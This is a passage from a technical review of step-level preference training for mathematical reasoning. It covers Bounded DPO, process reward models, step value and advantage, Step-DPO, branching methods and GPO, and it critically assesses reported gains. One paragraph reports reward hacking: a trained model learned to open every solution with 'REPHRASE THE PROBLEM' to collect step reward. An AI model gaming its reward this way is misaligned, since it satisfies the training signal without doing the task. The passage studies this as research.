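Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much the model can gain by lowering the probability of the rejected solution. It replaces $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ in the loss with the mixture $\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, which cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the rejected solution can contribute at most $0.1 \times \log 2 \approx 0.07$ to the gap, compared with 3.8 of the total of 4 in the last row of the earlier worked table. Any further increase in the gap has to come from the preferred solution. Cho and colleagues also prove that, for a single pair, the preferred solution keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, provided that every update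 reduces the loss.

Bounded DPO softens the credit problem as a side effect. By the formula in the table, once the rejected solution's log-probability has fallen by 3, each of its steps gets only about 5% of the push that a preferred step gets. A fall of 3 is very little for a solution of a hundred tokens, so training soon almost stops lowering the probability of its correct steps. The same happens to its incorrect steps, so the model learns almost nothing more from them.

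The experimental support on mathematics is weak. Cho and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model and report GSM8K accuracies of 27.5% for DPO, 26.9% with a likelihood term, 29.0% for DPO-Positive and 30.0% for Bounded DPO. They ran each configuration once, and the standard error of a difference at this level is about 1.8 points, so none of these gaps is convincing. Pan and colleagues compared DPO with and without the likelihood term on the same pairs, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the term raised accuracy on MATH500 from 90.4% to 92.8%. The gain is less than two standard errors, but it is in the same direction as the much larger effect that Pang and colleagues found on GSM8K.

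Another option is to leave the loss unchanged and discard the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tried this in a safety experiment, where DPO on pairs of mostly similar refusals had cut the rate at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusals more than adding a likelihood term did. In mathematics, such a filter may first discard pairs of solutions that differ in one calculation, which are the most informative pairs for locating an error.

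Yuan and colleagues sketch a remedy that applies a mask to the tokens in a solution. A penalty keeps the mask sparse, so that only some tokens enter the comparison. The coefficient can then differ between parts of a solution, which is necessary for training to treat correct and incorrect steps differently.

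## What makes a step good: correctness, value and advantage

The literature uses three tests to tell good steps from bad ones. A step is correct if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. A partial solution has high value if a given model usually reaches the right answer from there. A step has high advantage if it raises that model's chance of reaching the right answer. Correctness depends only on the written solution, while value and advantage also depend on the model that finishes it.

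### The formulas

Let $\mu$ be the model that completes the solution, and let $R$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a problem $x$, earlier steps $s_{<i}$ and a next step $s_i$, the value, Q-function and advantage are

$$V^\mu(x, s_{<i}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R \mid x, s_{<i}\big]$$

$$Q^\mu(x, s_{<i}; s_i) = V^\mu(x, s_{\le i})$$

$$A^\mu(x, s_{<i}; s_i) = Q^\mu(x, s_{<i}; s_i) - V^\mu(x, s_{<i})$$

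Adding a step to a text has only one outcome, so the Q-function of a step is the value of the longer text. In reinforcement learning generally, an action can have several outcomes, so its Q-function differs from the value of the state that follows. The value used here counts only final answers and applies to any model, unlike the $V^*$ in the earlier argument about token credit.

Suppose that the model $\mu$ completes a partial solution ten times and succeeds in eight. After a good next step it succeeds in nine out of ten attempts, and after a bad one in only one. The advantages are $0.9 - 0.8 = +0.1$ and $0.1 - 0.8 = -0.7$. They differ so much in size because the value before a step is the average of the values after it, weighted by how often $\mu$ would write each step. If these were the only two possible next steps, $\mu$ would have to write the good one seven times out of eight to give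 a value of 0.8. A model that is already likely to succeed therefore gains little from another good step but loses a lot from a bad one.

The advantages of all the steps in a solution add up to $R - V^\mu(x)$. If the model solves $64^2 - 36^2$ in 80% of attempts, the advantages in the rejected solution total $-0.8$. If the five sound steps in that solution raise the value to 0.95, the last step, which ends in 1400, has an advantage of $-0.95$.

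Value and advantage rank two steps the same way when both follow the same text, because advantage subtracts the same number from both values. The rankings can differ when the steps follow different text. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a search procedure that compares values. It keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because the solution was already promising, and drops a step that raises the chance by 0.20 in a less promising solution.

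### Where the three tests disagree

The following steps might occur in attempts at $64^2 - 36^2$. The values are invented for illustration.

| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rewrite $64^2$ as $2^{12}$, which doesn't help | Yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Write $64 - 36 = 18$, which the model often notices and corrects | No | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
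| After that slip, write $100 \times 18 = 2800$ as the final answer | No | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.30 |

The true but useless step has the same advantage as the arithmetic error. The last step is false, but it has the highest advantage in the table because it cancels the earlier slip.

Restating the problem is harmless, but rewarding it can ruin training. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a reward that included the value of each step under a second model. The trained model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which has a high value because a capable model can still succeed after it. In one such solution, the model counted 104,005 ways to choose 4 people from 25; the correct number is 12,650. An advantage-based reward for that opening line would be about zero.

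People who judge steps directly have to decide how to rate a step that only restates earlier ones. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), which a language model applies to solutions in several subjects, rates a correct but redundant step "OK" and reserves "GOOD" for steps that show reasonable direction. Such judgements may not be very reliable. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that answer questions by searching for documents, reports an audit of step labels using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Agreement was high on answer steps (0.82) but close to chance on whether a reasoning step added useful information (0.12).

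Rubrics also differ on how to label a valid step that leads to a dead end. In the *VersaPRM* rubric, a logical attempt can be "GOOD" even if it turns out to lead in the wrong direction. Lightman and colleagues let annotators mark a valid but poor suggestion as neutral. In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) defend judging steps by value instead. They argue that if a model tends to go wrong after a certain correct step, it may do better to avoid that step when there are safer alternatives. This makes sense if the aim is to raise the current model's score, but it could also teach the model to avoid a valid method that it would have been able to use after more training.

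Value is less useful when wrong reasoning reaches a right answer, because the finished solution has a value of 1 whatever it contains. Estimated advantages can still reveal the bad step, as they do in an example from Setlur, Garg and colleagues. In the problem, Betty has half the money for a \$100 wallet. The solution states that she needs $100 \times 2 = 200$ dollars, but never uses this figure and reaches the correct answer of 5 dollars. However, the method fails if the model habitually writes such a step and still gets the answer right, because its completions then make the step look useful.

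### The completing model changes the answer

A very strong completing model can repair almost any mistake, and a very weak one fails whatever it is given. Neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues examine this with a "best-of-$K$" model, which writes $K$ completions and keeps a correct one if there is one. If a single completion succeeds with probability $Q$, the best-of-$K$ model succeeds with probability

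$$1 - (1 - Q)^K$$

The table applies this formula to two pairs of steps. On the easy problem, a single completion succeeds with probability 0.9 after the good step and 0.1 after the bad one. On the hard problem, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02.

| $K$ | Difference in value, easy problem | Difference in value, hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
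| 128 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

On the easy problem, a stronger completing model makes the steps harder to tell apart. On the hard problem, the steps become easier to tell apart as the model gets stronger, up to a point, and then harder. The right strength depends on the problem, so no single model is best for a whole dataset.

Experiments with search show a similar pattern. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model searched for solutions to MATH problems, advantages measured under its best-of-4 version helped more than those measured under best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model gave a better measure of progress than the larger model itself.

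It is less clear how much the choice of model matters for DPO. Hwang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 5,800 step-level pairs, using different models to locate the bad step. GSM8K accuracy was 68.5% with a fine-tuned version of Mistral, 66.8% with a stronger DeepSeek model and 69.1% with GPT-4. Sampling error could explain these differences. The model that located the bad step also wrote the preferred text in each pair, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality.

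### How researchers label steps

Human annotation comes closest to measuring correctness alone. Lightman and colleagues, however, defined a positive step as correct and reasonable, and a negative one as incorrect or unreasonable. They used labels only up to the first incorrect step, partly to limit the cost of labelling. This also avoids deciding whether a valid deduction from a false number counts as correct.

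A strong language model can check steps more cheaply. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model check every step of 860,000 solutions. Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the first wrong step and continue correctly from there. When they had earlier asked it only to complete the solutions, it tended to point out the error instead.

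Even with a perfect judge, the location of the first error depends on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates proof steps into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and marks the first step that is not justified, even if it is true. ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM*'s verifier flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench did in 158 solutions at one point in training and in 379 at a later point. The paper suggests that the difference in conventions is the main reason for its disagreement with ProcessBench, but does not test this. Formal checking can also reject a sound step, as it did in one example where the translation used a lemma in a form that the Lean library didn't accept.

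Math-Shepherd labels steps without a judge. A model completes the solution several times from each step, and a program checks the final answers. Zhang and colleagues used this method with eight completions per step. Their "soft" label is the fraction of completions that succeed, which estimates the step's value. Their "hard" label is positive if at least one succeeds, so the bad step from the first example, with a value of 0.1, has a 57% chance of a positive label ($1 - 0.9^8$).

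Eight completions give only a rough estimate of the value. By the formula used earlier for benchmark scores, the standard error is 0.11 when the value is 0.9 and at most 0.18, when the value is 0.5. An advantage combines the errors of two estimates, and in the first example its standard error is 0.18 for both steps. The loss of 0.7 after the bad step is therefore clear, but the gain of 0.1 after the good one is too small to distinguish from noise. Reducing the standard error of each advantage to 0.05 would take 100 completions before the step and 100 after it.

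At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. One way to reduce this number is to look only for the step where completions begin to fail. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM, an automated labelling method, finds this step by binary search. It tests a step in the middle, then continues in the half that must contain the change, so a 16-step solution needs about 4 tests instead of 16. The search assumes that once completions start to fail, they also fail from every later step.

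### First error and first pit

The first pit mentioned earlier is the point where completions begin to fail, and it is easy to confuse with the first incorrect step. In practice, Hwang and colleagues define it as the first step from which none of $k$ completions succeeds, usually with $k = 4$.

The pit therefore depends on the number of attempts, $k$, as well as the model. When Hwang and colleagues raised $k$ from 4 to 8, 16 and 32, the average position of the pit on MATH moved from step 1.86 to 2.19, 2.61 and 3.13. The solutions were the same, but the model had more chances to succeed from a doubtful step. If a sound first step leaves the model with a 17% chance of success, four completions will all fail nearly half the time, and the method will then label that step a pit. Many of the earliest pits may therefore mark difficult problems rather than wrong steps. However, training with the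 later pits did not improve accuracy on MATH, which stayed between 17.1% and 17.5%.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared pits directly with the errors that people had marked in ProcessBench. Four open models completed the solutions, with eight attempts per step. The paper also measured how often each model solved the bare problem, which is $V^\mu(x)$ in the notation above. Pits that came too early were concentrated on problems that the model rarely solved, where it failed even from sound steps. Pits that came too late arose when the model corrected the first error but not later ones. For the stronger Qwen model, these late pits were concentrated on problems it usually solved. On problems that a model usually solved, the pit was often close to the first error, but when it missed, it tended to fall a little late.

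### What process reward models measure

A trained PRM can score steps without completions, but what its scores measure depends on its training labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a model trained on completions learns to predict future success, which makes it a value model. They tested how much this matters by training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on three kinds of labels.

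| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Accuracy when choosing from 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Strong model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The F1 columns come from ProcessBench and measure how well each PRM finds the first error, combining its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Human labels did best on average with less than a third of the data, but the test favours labels of correctness because its answer key is based on human judgements of correctness. Completion labels did best on GSM8K, whose problems are easy for the completing models, and worst on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that a completing model's success is a reasonable stand-in for correctness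 only when the model is reliable.

The last column gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the PRM picks one of eight solutions. The order is reversed here, but the best and worst differ by only a point. Majority voting did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues also kept only the solutions for which the strong model and the completions gave the same location for the error. About 40% survived, so the two labelling methods disagreed on most solutions.

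PRMs trained to judge correctness can be biased. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that Qwen-PRM-7B recognises 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. They attribute this partly to unbalanced training data. In the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. The bias isn't universal. GenPRM-7B, which they also tested, recognises 52% of correct steps and 74% of incorrect ones. The same high score can therefore mean different things from different PRMs.

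Some recent methods keep correctness and value separate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two PRMs, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that each have one output for whether a step is correct and another for whether the solution is likely to succeed.

Others reward progress, which is another name for advantage. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues trained a model to predict advantages under a separate completing model. Search guided by its predictions was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with a model that scores only the outcome, and more efficient than search guided by values. These results support measuring progress rather than value, but they do not show that progress is a better signal than correctness, because neither comparison involved correctness labels. In *Beyond Step Pruning*, Zhao, Min and colleagues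 use the same quantity to select steps from reference solutions for DPO training. They call it relative accuracy and define it as the model's accuracy after seeing a step minus its accuracy before. They favour steps that raise accuracy a lot and that the model would have been unlikely to write itself.

Progress can also be a ratio. Ding and colleagues divide the value after a step by the value of the bare problem and cap the result at 1, so that strong and weak completing models give more comparable labels. If the bare problem has a value of 0.8, a step with a value of 0.9 gets a label of 1 and one with a value of 0.1 gets 0.125. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) also judges steps by relative progress, in programming. For first steps, and for steps that follow text with an estimated value of zero, it instead requires a value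 of at least 0.5, which would reject a sound first step on a problem that the model usually fails. A manual check of 450 labels led to 46 corrections.

*ProCredit* (2026) measures progress without using a model to complete the task from each step. It trains agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and defines progress as the fraction of a task's automatic checks that currently pass. In one example, the agent must change the time of one alarm and switch off two others. Reading the list of alarms doesn't raise the score, but each correct change makes one more check pass, even if the agent never finishes. These scores don't depend on any model's ability or on random sampling. However, they require a program that can check partial results, and GSM8K and MATH supply only a final answer to check.

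## Comparing single steps after a shared prefix

When the preferred and rejected solutions start with identical text, DPO does not directly raise or lower the probability of that text. Independently sampled solutions soon diverge in wording, so several methods construct pairs that share an opening. They take a partial solution, attach two different continuations, and train the model to prefer one over the other.

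### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, reduce each continuation to a single step. Let $s_{<k}$ be the shared prefix, $s_w$ a correct next step and $s_l$ an incorrect one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

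Because the prefix cancels, this loss is identical to the ordinary DPO loss on two truncated solutions, one ending in $s_w$ and the other in $s_l$. Step-DPO therefore changes the training data rather than the loss function. The loss does not directly raise or lower the probability of the correct steps before the error, and the text after the error is left out of training.

In the running example, the prefix is the first five steps of the solution to $64^2 - 36^2$. The preferred step finds a sum of 100 and a difference of 28, and the rejected step ends in 1400. Suppose the reference model gives these steps log-probabilities of $-6$ and $-5$, and training moves them to $-5$ and $-8$. With $\beta = 0.4$, the value that Lai and colleagues used for all but their 72-billion-parameter models, the implicit reward gap is $0.4 \times (1 + 3) = 1.6$. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.184, and the weight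 on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

Cutting the solutions short should also reduce likelihood displacement, because it leaves few shared words after the error. The paper's training curves can't confirm this prediction, because they show the gap between the two rewards, which can widen even while both steps lose probability.

The pairs come from a pipeline with three stages:

1. **Collect errors.** The model to be trained solves problems with known answers, with a prompt that makes it number its steps. Only solutions with a wrong final answer go forward.
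2. **Locate the first error.** A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first incorrect one. That step becomes $s_l$, and the steps before it become the prefix.
3. **Resample the step.** The model continues from the prefix several times. From a continuation that reaches the right answer, the first step becomes $s_w$.

A continuation can reach the right answer despite a bad first step, so a person or GPT-4 may also need to filter out preferred steps that are incorrect. Neither has to write a correction, which keeps the pipeline fairly cheap. Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000 pairs.

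The third stage does not guarantee that the two steps attempt the same thing. In the running example, the rejected step finishes the calculation, while the preferred one stops before the multiplication that went wrong. Training on this pair teaches the model to avoid 1400, but could also teach it to write shorter steps and put off the difficult part. That might be useful, since smaller steps are often safer, but it would not teach the model to multiply correctly.

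### How much Step-DPO gains

Lai and colleagues compared DPO with Step-DPO using 5,000 pairs for each. They started from two Qwen2 models they had fine-tuned on worked solutions, and measured accuracy on the 5,000 MATH test problems.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 54.8 | 61.7 |
| DPO | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| Step-DPO | 55.8 | 64.1 |

The standard error of a difference between two of these scores is about 1.0 point if their errors are independent and about 0.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Step-DPO's lead of 0.8 points over DPO at 7 billion parameters could easily be chance. Its lead of 1.6 points at 72 billion is between 1.6 and 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive.

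There is much better evidence that Step-DPO improves on no preference training. All eight models that Lai and colleagues trained on the full dataset scored higher on MATH than before, by 1.0 to 3.0 points and 1.8 on average. The gains on GSM8K were smaller, from 0 to 1.6 points. Among the models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, the two with at least 70 billion parameters gained most on MATH, which the researchers attribute to untapped potential in larger models. Doubling the data from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs helped little. The 7-billion-parameter model stayed at 55.8%, and the 72-billion-parameter model rose from 64.1% to 64.7%.

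Even if the lead over DPO is real, the comparison doesn't show what causes it. Moving from DPO to Step-DPO stops the penalty on sound steps before the error, which was the original motivation. But it also removes all the text after the error and uses a judge to locate the error, while ordinary DPO pairs need only an answer checker. The choice of $\beta$ may matter too. At $\beta = 0.4$, a pair's weight falls to 0.12 once the log-ratios differ by 5. That difference averages 0.17 per token over a 30-token step, but only 0.017 over a 300-token solution. A value of $\beta$ that suits single steps may therefore reduce the weight of whole-solution pairs too early.

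Lai and colleagues also tracked how well the two models distinguished preferred from rejected text in 3,000 held-out pairs. The DPO model did worse than the Step-DPO model, and its reward gap was small and soon stopped growing. They conclude that DPO cannot pinpoint errors. If the held-out pairs were single steps, as the description of the experiment suggests, they resembled Step-DPO's training data, which gave the Step-DPO model an advantage.

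### Who should write the preferred step

In a further comparison, GPT-4 rather than the model itself wrote the corrected steps. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.1% on MATH with GPT-4's steps and 55.8% with its own. The difference is smaller than the standard error, so the experiment does not establish that self-written steps are better.

There is a reasonable argument that the model should write the preferred steps itself. Lai and colleagues point out that a step written by someone else has a much lower probability under the model, and say that this probability is hard to raise in training. DPO's use of ratios makes this worse. Suppose training adds 5 to a step's log-probability. If the step started at $-6$, its probability rises from 0.25% to 37%, and the model will now write it often. If it started at $-40$, the loss improves by the same amount, but the model will still practically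 never write the step.

Setlur and colleagues found something similar in supervised training. They compared training on solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini with training on solutions by a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, using the same problems and one solution per problem. Accuracy was more than one percentage point higher with the smaller model's solutions. The base model assigned these solutions higher probability before training, which Setlur and colleagues suggest made them easier to fit without memorisation.

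Zhao and colleagues instead train on reference steps that the model would have been unlikely to write, because it can learn the most from them. Both arguments could hold within limits. The model has little to learn from a step it already writes reliably, but a short training run may not be enough to teach it a step very unlike those it usually writes.

### Branching errors off correct solutions

Step-DPO starts from a wrong solution and needs a judge to find the error. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids the judge by starting from a solution with the right final answer. It picks an intermediate step at random and has the model rewrite everything after that step until it reaches a wrong answer. The original solution is preferred and the rewritten one rejected. The steps before the branch come from a successful solution, so they are probably sound, and the error must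 come later.

A capable model may keep reasoning correctly, so Lu and colleagues induce mistakes by raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Because a constant high temperature sometimes produced garbled text, they start at 1.1 and add 0.05 at each step, up to 1.4. The resulting mistakes may differ from those the model makes at normal temperatures, and teaching a model to avoid errors it seldom makes has limited value.

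The method depends on every step of the original solutions being correct. Lu and colleagues discard solutions that contain words such as "error" or "apologies", which indicate a correction along the way. They checked 87 of the remaining solutions and found mistakes in 2 of the 369 steps. At least for this model and these training problems, a correct answer seems to be decent evidence of correct steps when the problem is open-ended. It would be weaker evidence on multiple-choice questions.

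Lu and colleagues describe their loss as applying only to the steps after the branch. The prefix cancels here too, so the loss is identical to ordinary DPO on the two whole solutions. Unlike Step-DPO, the method keeps both continuations to the end. If the rewritten part contains three sound steps before its first mistake, the loss pushes down all three as usual, because the branch shows only that the mistake comes somewhere after it, not at which step.

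The training set mixes branched pairs with ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. To separate the effect of branching from that of extra data, Lu and colleagues also trained DPO on about the same number of ordinary pairs. The table compares the two.

| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, Step-Controlled | MATH, DPO | MATH, Step-Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, own fine-tune | 79.0 | 80.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
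| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 81.4 | 81.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.2 | 88.5 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

Branching scored higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.0 point on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH. This is somewhat better evidence than the Step-DPO ablation, because it covers more models and neither method uses a judge. Even so, only two of the differences, both on MATH, reach about two standard errors. The MathCoder result is also weaker than it looks, because DPO with fewer than half as many pairs scored 42.9% on MATH with that model, higher than DPO with the full number and only 0.4 points below Step-Controlled DPO. If adding data can lower a score by nearly two points, two-point differences between methods need repeated runs to be convincing.

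Lu and colleagues coloured the tokens of wrong solutions by implicit reward to see whether the model had learned where errors lie. One GSM8K solution has $4 \times (12 - 4)$ for "4 less than a dozen". A MATH solution, which should find the remainder of $8 \cdot 10^{18} + 1^{18}$ after division by 9, adds the remainders of 8 and $10^{18}$ instead of multiplying them. In both cases, the colouring from Step-Controlled DPO highlights the mistake and the colouring from DPO does not.

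According to the captions of these maps, darker tokens have a higher implicit reward, which would mean that training made the dark errors more likely. The key is probably reversed. Reporting the share of annotated errors that receive the lowest reward in their solution would have settled the question.

### Per-step pairs and eight times the data

The most striking result in favour of step-level pairs is Setlur and colleagues' earlier finding that per-step DPO matched supervised training on about eight times as many problems. Ordinary DPO got worse as they added problems. Tuning $\beta$ could not fully prevent this, and pairing correct and incorrect solutions whose wording differed as much as possible helped only a little.

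An eightfold increase in data lowers the error rate only modestly, because supervised training improves slowly as data is added. Setlur and colleagues estimate that its error rate falls in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. Eight times the data therefore removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, so a model that fails 60% of MATH problems would fail about 54%. This gain is still larger than most in this literature. Training only on the model's own correct solutions had the same effect as doubling the data.

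For each problem, they sample eight incorrect solutions and estimate the value after every step by having a model try five times to complete the solution from there. They cut each incorrect solution after the first step with the lowest value and pair the truncated text with a complete correct solution. Unlike the pairs in Step-DPO, the two texts need not share a prefix, so sound steps that are worded differently remain a problem.

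A fuller version of the method applies the same procedure to solutions that reach the right answer. If the value drops sharply at some step, the text up to that step becomes a rejected example. Step-DPO never examines bad steps in these solutions because its first stage discards every correct answer. On MATH, the fuller version had a lower error rate at every dataset size that Setlur and colleagues tried.

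They also built a test for such steps by inserting misleading steps into correct solutions and training a model on the result. This model performed worse than the original supervised model and was more prone to write misleading steps. Per-step DPO then raised its accuracy by more than six points. This is fairly direct evidence that penalising low-value steps can undo a tendency to write them, although the experimenters had deliberately trained that tendency into the model.

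### The equivalence with advantage-weighted learning

Setlur and colleagues explain the success of per-step pairs with a theorem. It connects DPO to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to imitate its own steps, with more weight given to those with a high advantage.

Take a prefix $h$ that the reference model has written for some problem. Sample two next steps, $a$ and $b$, from the same model. Then draw the label at random, so that $a$ is preferred with probability

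$$P(a \succ b \mid h) = \sigma\big(A(h,a) - A(h,b)\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage under some fixed completing model. The theorem states that DPO on such pairs has the same optimum as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_i e^{A(x, s_{<i};\, s_i)/\beta}\, \log \pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})\right]$$

The proof shows that both problems have the same solution:

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{A(h,a)/\beta}$$

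At a given prefix $h$, the weighted objective is a sum of the terms $\log \pi(a \mid h)$ with weights $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{A(h,a)/\beta}$. The probabilities $\pi(a \mid h)$ must add up to one, so the sum is largest when they are proportional to the weights, which is the formula above.

For DPO, write $p$ for the probability that $a$ is preferred and $\Delta$ for the implicit reward gap between $a$ and $b$. The expected loss on the pair is

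$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, that is, when $\Delta = A(h,a) - A(h,b)$. If this holds for every pair of steps, then $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the advantage plus a constant that depends only on the prefix, which gives the same formula again. The argument is the original DPO derivation with a step in place of a solution and an advantage in place of a reward. Because the value before the step cancels, the value gap between the two steps would serve equally well.

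### Do the theorem's premises hold?

The theorem's most important premise is that the labels are random. Values lie between 0 and 1, so two steps after the same prefix can differ in advantage by at most 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. The theorem therefore requires 27% of the labels to favour the wrong step even when one step guarantees success and the other guarantees failure. Step-DPO and the per-step experiments instead always label as preferred the step or solution that their procedure rates higher.

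This matters because DPO uses the proportion of reversed labels to estimate how much better one step is than the other. The table shows the effect of removing the reversed labels, for $\beta = 0.1$. The last two columns give the factor by which the optimal model multiplies the odds of the better step against the worse one.

| Value after better step | Value after worse step | Random labels favouring better step | Factor, random labels | Factor, certain labels |
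|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 69% | about 3,000 | unlimited |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 51% | 1.6 | unlimited |

With random labels, the optimal model almost eliminates the disastrous step and only slightly discourages the one that is nearly as good. With deterministic labels, the best-fitting gap is infinite in both cases, as it was for whole solutions labelled by an answer checker. These labels show which step is better but not by how much, so the optimum cannot weight steps by advantage.

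The pairs also come from a different distribution than the theorem assumes. In the theorem, the reference model writes the prefix and both steps that follow it. In the main experiments, the preferred text was a complete solution, usually by GPT-4 or Gemini, that did not continue from the rejected solution's prefix. Step-DPO comes closer because the model writes both steps after the same prefix, but it compares steps only at the first error in a solution. The theorem assumes enough comparisons at every prefix to determine the model's behaviour there.

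Even where the premises hold, the theorem describes only the end of training, and two methods with the same optimum may produce quite different models after a few hundred updates. The weights in the reinforcement learning objective are always positive, so it lowers a bad step's probability only by raising the probabilities of competing steps. DPO lowers the bad step's probability directly, and can therefore cause likelihood displacement during training.

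Setlur and colleagues did satisfy the sampling conditions in a small experiment. The task was to write out the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. The first node after the centre is hard to choose, and the rest of the path follows from it. Per-step DPO quickly reduced the test error when it started from a supervised model whose training had been stopped early, but it gave no improvement over supervised training when it started from a model trained for too long. The overtrained model had memorised the hard node, so its completions succeeded and the estimated advantages no longer distinguished that node from the others.

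The theorem is best read as describing what an ideal version of per-step DPO would learn. The eightfold gain is evidence for the practical method, but it does not test the theorem, and using the theorem to explain the gain would require further argument.

### Choosing which steps to train on

Solutions can also branch at steps other than the first error. *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) branches at the critical step, which is the one with the highest advantage, meaning that it raises the estimated value most. The method estimates each step's value by completing the solution four times from that step, then samples new continuations from the critical step. A correct and an incorrect continuation form a pair.

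This almost reverses the logic of Step-DPO. GPO branches just after the step that helped the solution most, whereas Step-DPO branches just before a step that damaged it. In the running example, the critical step might be the difference of squares formula, because it makes the rest of the calculation easy. As the algorithm constructs the pairs, both solutions contain the critical step, so DPO does not directly raise or lower its probability, and the model learns only what to do after it. The critical step therefore marks a promising place from which to continue, although its name suggests that training teaches the step itself.

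Yu and colleagues trained two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, one with DPO and one with DPO on GPO's pairs. The test sets included BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests covering many subjects. The standard errors below treat the two models' results as independent.

| Test set | Problems | DPO | GPO with DPO | Difference | Standard error |
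|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 82.40 | 86.80 | 4.40 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 86.05 | 88.48 | 2.43 | 1.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3,250 | 63.20 | 64.25 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 57.08 | 58.93 | 1.85 | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2,407 | 48.28 | 51.93 | 3.65 | 1.4 |

The difference is largest on MATH500 but most convincing on MMLU, which has 28 times as many problems. GPO also improved on the baseline on every test set with each of four other training methods. That consistency is hard to attribute to chance, though the comparisons are not independent because they share test problems and a base model.

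Yu and colleagues describe the results as averages over three runs. However, every score on MATH500 and the 30-problem AIME competition sets corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. An average of three differing runs would give a whole number only about a third of the time, so these scores may come from single runs. Either way, the AIME gains of one or two problems mean little.

The most useful control branches from a random step instead of the critical one. With the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, accuracy on MATH500 was 87.9% with critical steps, 79.9% with random steps and 79.6% without branching, so nearly the whole gain came from the choice of step. The same ordering held for DPO. The Step-DPO ablation lacks this control, which would have shown how much locating the error contributes.

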